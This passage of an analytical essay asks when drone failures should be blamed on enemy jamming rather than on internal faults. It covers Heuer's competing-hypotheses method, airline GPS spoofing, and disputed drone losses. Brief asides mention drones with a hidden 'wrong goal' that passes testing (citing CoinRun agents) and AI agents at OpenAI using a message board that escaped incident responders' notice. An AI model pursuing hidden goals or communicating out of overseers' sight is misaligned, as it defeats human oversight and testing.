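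Heuer also described pressures from the job itself. Staff who watch for a particular threat tend to overestimate its probability, and the crew member who monitors the electronic warfare feed could do the same. American analysts said that before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war they had compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not examined the accumulated evidence as a whole. Once analysts have put a judgement in writing, they and their organisation have a stake in defending it. Most of Heuer's evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and he acknowledged that it is hard to show that any particular historical mistake had these causes.

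#### Does analysis of competing hypotheses help?

Heuer's best-known remedy is analysis of competing hypotheses, which he describes in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, calls Heuer's work "widely influential today".

An analyst using the method draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst goes row by row, checking whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and removes any evidence that fits them all equally well, such as the drone's clean status page. The analyst then looks down each column for evidence against that explanation, and usually favours the explanation with the least against it. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be false, reports on all the explanations, and lists future events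 that would change their mind.

In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer advises analysts to keep an explanation on the list until they have disproved it or at least searched systematically for evidence of it. His example is enemy deception, because good deception leaves little evidence. The same reasoning supports keeping a wrong goal on the list, since it triggers no warning.

Heuer calls the method "surprisingly effective", but a later trial was less encouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it didn't follow all the steps. The evidence that it reduced their tendency to favour their first idea was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. This was only one trial with one task. One possible weakness of the method is that ranking explanations by the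 evidence against them makes it easy to forget the base rates. For a drone unit, the most useful step may be the first one, writing down all the explanations.

### Pilots and false terrain warnings

Heuer mentions that an attacker can provoke several false alarms so that the defenders take the next one less seriously. Spoofing has had a similar effect since late 2023 on airline pilots, who are not its intended targets. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of high ground and calls out "Pull up!" if it predicts a collision. A false position can set off this warning at cruising height, where there is no terrain to hit.

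OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), produced by 950 pilots, controllers and other aviation specialists, reports that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in early 2024 and 1,500 a day by late summer. It affected 41,000 flights from 15 July to 15 August. The terrain warning system often kept malfunctioning after the genuine GPS signal returned, and some false warnings continued until landing.

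False warnings had become so common that crews distrusted warnings and reacted late. Some pilots said they had missed valid warnings of other kinds because spoofing had set off so many alerts at once. Crews also grew tired of reporting spoofing, and one comment read, "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting."

Pilots also have some official support for ignoring the system. OPSGROUP advised crews to switch off its look-ahead function at cruising altitude if their procedures allowed it. This is sensible at 11,000 metres, but a pilot who has learned at that height that "Pull up!" means spoofing may hesitate on hearing the same warning near a mountain.

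The evidence for late reactions comes from people who volunteered for the group or answered its survey, and worried pilots were probably more likely to do either. Of nearly 2,000 respondents, about 70 percent rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme. OPSGROUP warned that crews might take genuine terrain warnings less seriously, but it did not claim to have measured this.

#### What has happened since

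The interference has continued. The airline association IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives these rates of satellite-signal loss, based on data that aircraft recorded automatically:

| Year | Signal losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate had almost stopped rising by 2025, but was about twice the 2021 rate. These figures count lost signals, so they don't show how many false terrain warnings crews heard. The warnings did continue, though. RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* describes how both satellite receivers failed and the warning sounded on a Boeing 737 near Tel Aviv in July 2025. Hunt, in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports more such warnings around conflict zones, including the region of the Iran war.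 Slides from September 2026 by ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, still list false warnings and switched-off systems, but they summarise OPSGROUP's work, so they aren't independent evidence.

Voluntary reports probably miss most incidents. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a manager at the equipment maker Honeywell says that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reports of 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, and that people believe the true number is 50 times higher, or 300,000, although he doesn't explain where the multiplier comes from. IATA encourages airlines to share automatic recordings because they are more consistent than crew reports. A drone unit could likewise have its software record every loss of signal, because operators may stop reporting spoofing once they are used to it.

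IATA also tells airlines to confirm that faulty equipment did not cause an outage before they report interference to the radio frequency authority. This is a civilian version of a required search for internal causes. The check is necessary because crews may not know at first whether they have a technical fault or whether other aircraft nearby have the same problem, as Franklin (2026) notes for EASA in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*. If airlines published how often these checks found a broken receiver, other operators would have a base rate to start from.

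### Who gains from blaming the enemy?

A company may find it easier to admit that an enemy jammed its drone than that the drone was defective. Governments can also prefer to blame an outside cause, especially when a drone ends up in the wrong country. These explanations may still be true even when they are convenient.

#### The drones that entered Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, drones flew into Poland. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. The next day General Pavel Muraveiko, Belarus's chief of the general staff, said his forces had been tracking drones that had lost their way because of electronic warfare between Russia and Ukraine. He said Belarus had shot some down and had warned Poland and Lithuania. Reuters' *Belarus says it shot down some drones that went astray* (2025) noted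 that he did not say whose drones they were. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland and suggested that its drones could not fly that far, according to Michigan Public (2025).

The wreckage contradicts the suggestion about range. Polish authorities and several news organisations identified it as Russian, probably from Gerberas, cheap drones that can serve as decoys or carry explosives. The Belarusian account is harder to dismiss. Meduza's *Poland’s unwanted visitors* explains that Gerberas probably have basic antennas that are easy to jam or spoof, and that they had strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia before, though never in such numbers. The large number makes an accident somewhat less likely, but a single strong transmitter could have sent many similar drones off course at once. *Russian drones that hit Poland were strays, Belarusian Defense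 Ministry says*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, argues that Russia had been preparing cross-border operations for months.

Belarus is Russia's ally and had an interest in an innocent explanation. That interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that Muraveiko was wrong. His statement supplied no evidence. The drones' programmed routes, if investigators could recover them from the wrecks, would be much better evidence than anyone's motives.

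#### Western drones in Ukraine

Disputes over Western drones only weakly support the idea that makers use jamming as an excuse. The American company Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites four people who said the drones had struggled against Russian electronic warfare, one of whom said the company had misunderstood how jamming and terrain could disrupt flights. A company spokesperson replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Ukraine's security service stopped using another Anduril drone, the Altius, in 2024 because of jamming and frequent malfunctions. Anduril says its drones have hit many Russian targets.

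Anduril's drones have also failed with no enemy present. Two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, and a newer Ghost spun out of control during an exercise in Germany in January 2025. The company blamed the spin on a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, reports that the company also acknowledged several software faults, including one that made a launch tube recoil dangerously. These admissions suggest that the company isn't determined to blame the enemy, but they don't show how it would explain an unclear loss at the front, because the faults arose in tests and exercises, where there was no enemy to blame. Jamming is also a poor excuse for the failure of a weapon meant for use against Russia, because such a weapon is supposed to cope with jamming.

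Critics of the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, were the ones who brought up jamming. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Ukraine had paused further orders after the drone had trouble taking off in frontline trials. According to UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*, jamming had also disrupted the drone's link to its operator, and the launch catapult had mechanical problems. Helsing (2026) denied that Ukraine was holding off. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the drone and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more.

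Militarnyi's *WELT* describes a Ukrainian document in which the HX-2 hit its target in five out of 14 cases, and most of the misses were unrelated to Russian air defences. With so few cases, the true hit rate could be from about 13 to 65 percent. The listed problems included unstable video, which either a weak transmitter or a Russian jammer could cause, and the published account does not distinguish between the two. Work on the drone has continued, and DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) found Helsing still supplying drones to Ukraine in July.

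An investigator with no stake in the answer would help in all these disputes, as the NTSB did after the USS *John S. McCain* collision. But such an investigator could do little without flight records, which armed forces have good reasons to keep secret. Ukraine's forces cited the law on state secrets when they declined to discuss Anduril's equipment with Reuters. A list of which drones fail under which kinds of jamming would be very useful to Russia.

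### Secrecy and separate teams

Secrecy also stops people on the same side from comparing incidents. And when the wreckage is missing, there is often little to compare except the crews' own accounts.

The division of work inside an army can also keep the enemy explanation alive. Suppose a crew reports a detour as jamming. The report goes to the electronic warfare staff, who confirm that a jammer was active and close the file. The software engineers, who might have known that the same version had strayed in another sector, never see the report. The safety office doesn't investigate because nobody has called the detour an accident. Everyone has done their job properly, but the jamming explanation survives because nobody with other evidence has looked at it. It is unclear how often armies work this way. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where word of the agents' message board was slow to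 reach the leaders of incident response.

Shared incident records could bring such evidence together, but they have to record causes carefully. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) classifies the crashes as malfunctions of AI systems because the drones use AI, but the company says a rotor caused at least one of them. Anyone using such records to count AI failures would overcount. A military record would need the software version, the known transmitters and the confirmed cause, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer.

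A rule requiring a search for internal causes would send every report to the software engineers too, but nobody would have to stop suspecting the enemy. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that in November 2026 unknown hackers placed malicious software on an internal update server at Quantum Systems, a German company whose drones Ukraine uses. Engineers who inspect a drone's software after a strange flight could find a coding error or hostile code of this kind.

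American forces have adopted at least two measures of this general type. Since 2017 the US Navy has required its accident investigations to look for cyber attacks, but that is a search for the enemy rather than for internal causes. The US Army's manual on intelligence analysis includes Heuer's table of competing hypotheses, but analysts use it to judge an opponent's intentions. Neither measure requires anyone to check a drone's software after its crew has reported jamming.

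### The cost of distrusting a sound system

Making people more suspicious of their own equipment can also lead to deaths. OPSGROUP credits terrain warning systems with reducing crashes into the ground to very low levels over several decades. Spoofing gives these systems a false position, which can set off false warnings. Crews who stop trusting the systems lose their protection, but obeying every false warning is also dangerous. A sudden climb can bring an airliner close to other traffic or, at cruising height, slow it enough to risk a stall.

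Air-defence crews face a similar problem and have less time to solve it. If Patriot crews had responded to the loss of the Tornado by doubting every missile on their screens, they might have failed to stop one of the nine real missiles.

Suspicion of software can also become as hard to disprove as suspicion of an enemy. When a drone passes all its tests, someone can say that its wrong goal appears only in conditions the testers didn't think of. This is sometimes true, as the CoinRun agents showed, but someone could say it after any passed test. Careful people can also find problems that don't exist, as the auditors did when they wrongly flagged three harmless AI models. A commander can reduce this danger by writing down, before testing, which results would be good enough to return the drones to service.

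Investigations also take engineers away from other work. Suppose a force's drones make 300 detours under jamming each month, and a full software review takes one engineer two days. Reviewing every detour would occupy nearly 30 engineers full time. But a wrong goal would be present in every drone with the same software, so the force could review a random sample of 30 detours. Even if each review had a one-in-ten chance of exposing the wrong goal, 30 independent reviews would expose it about 96 percent of the time and would need only about three engineers.
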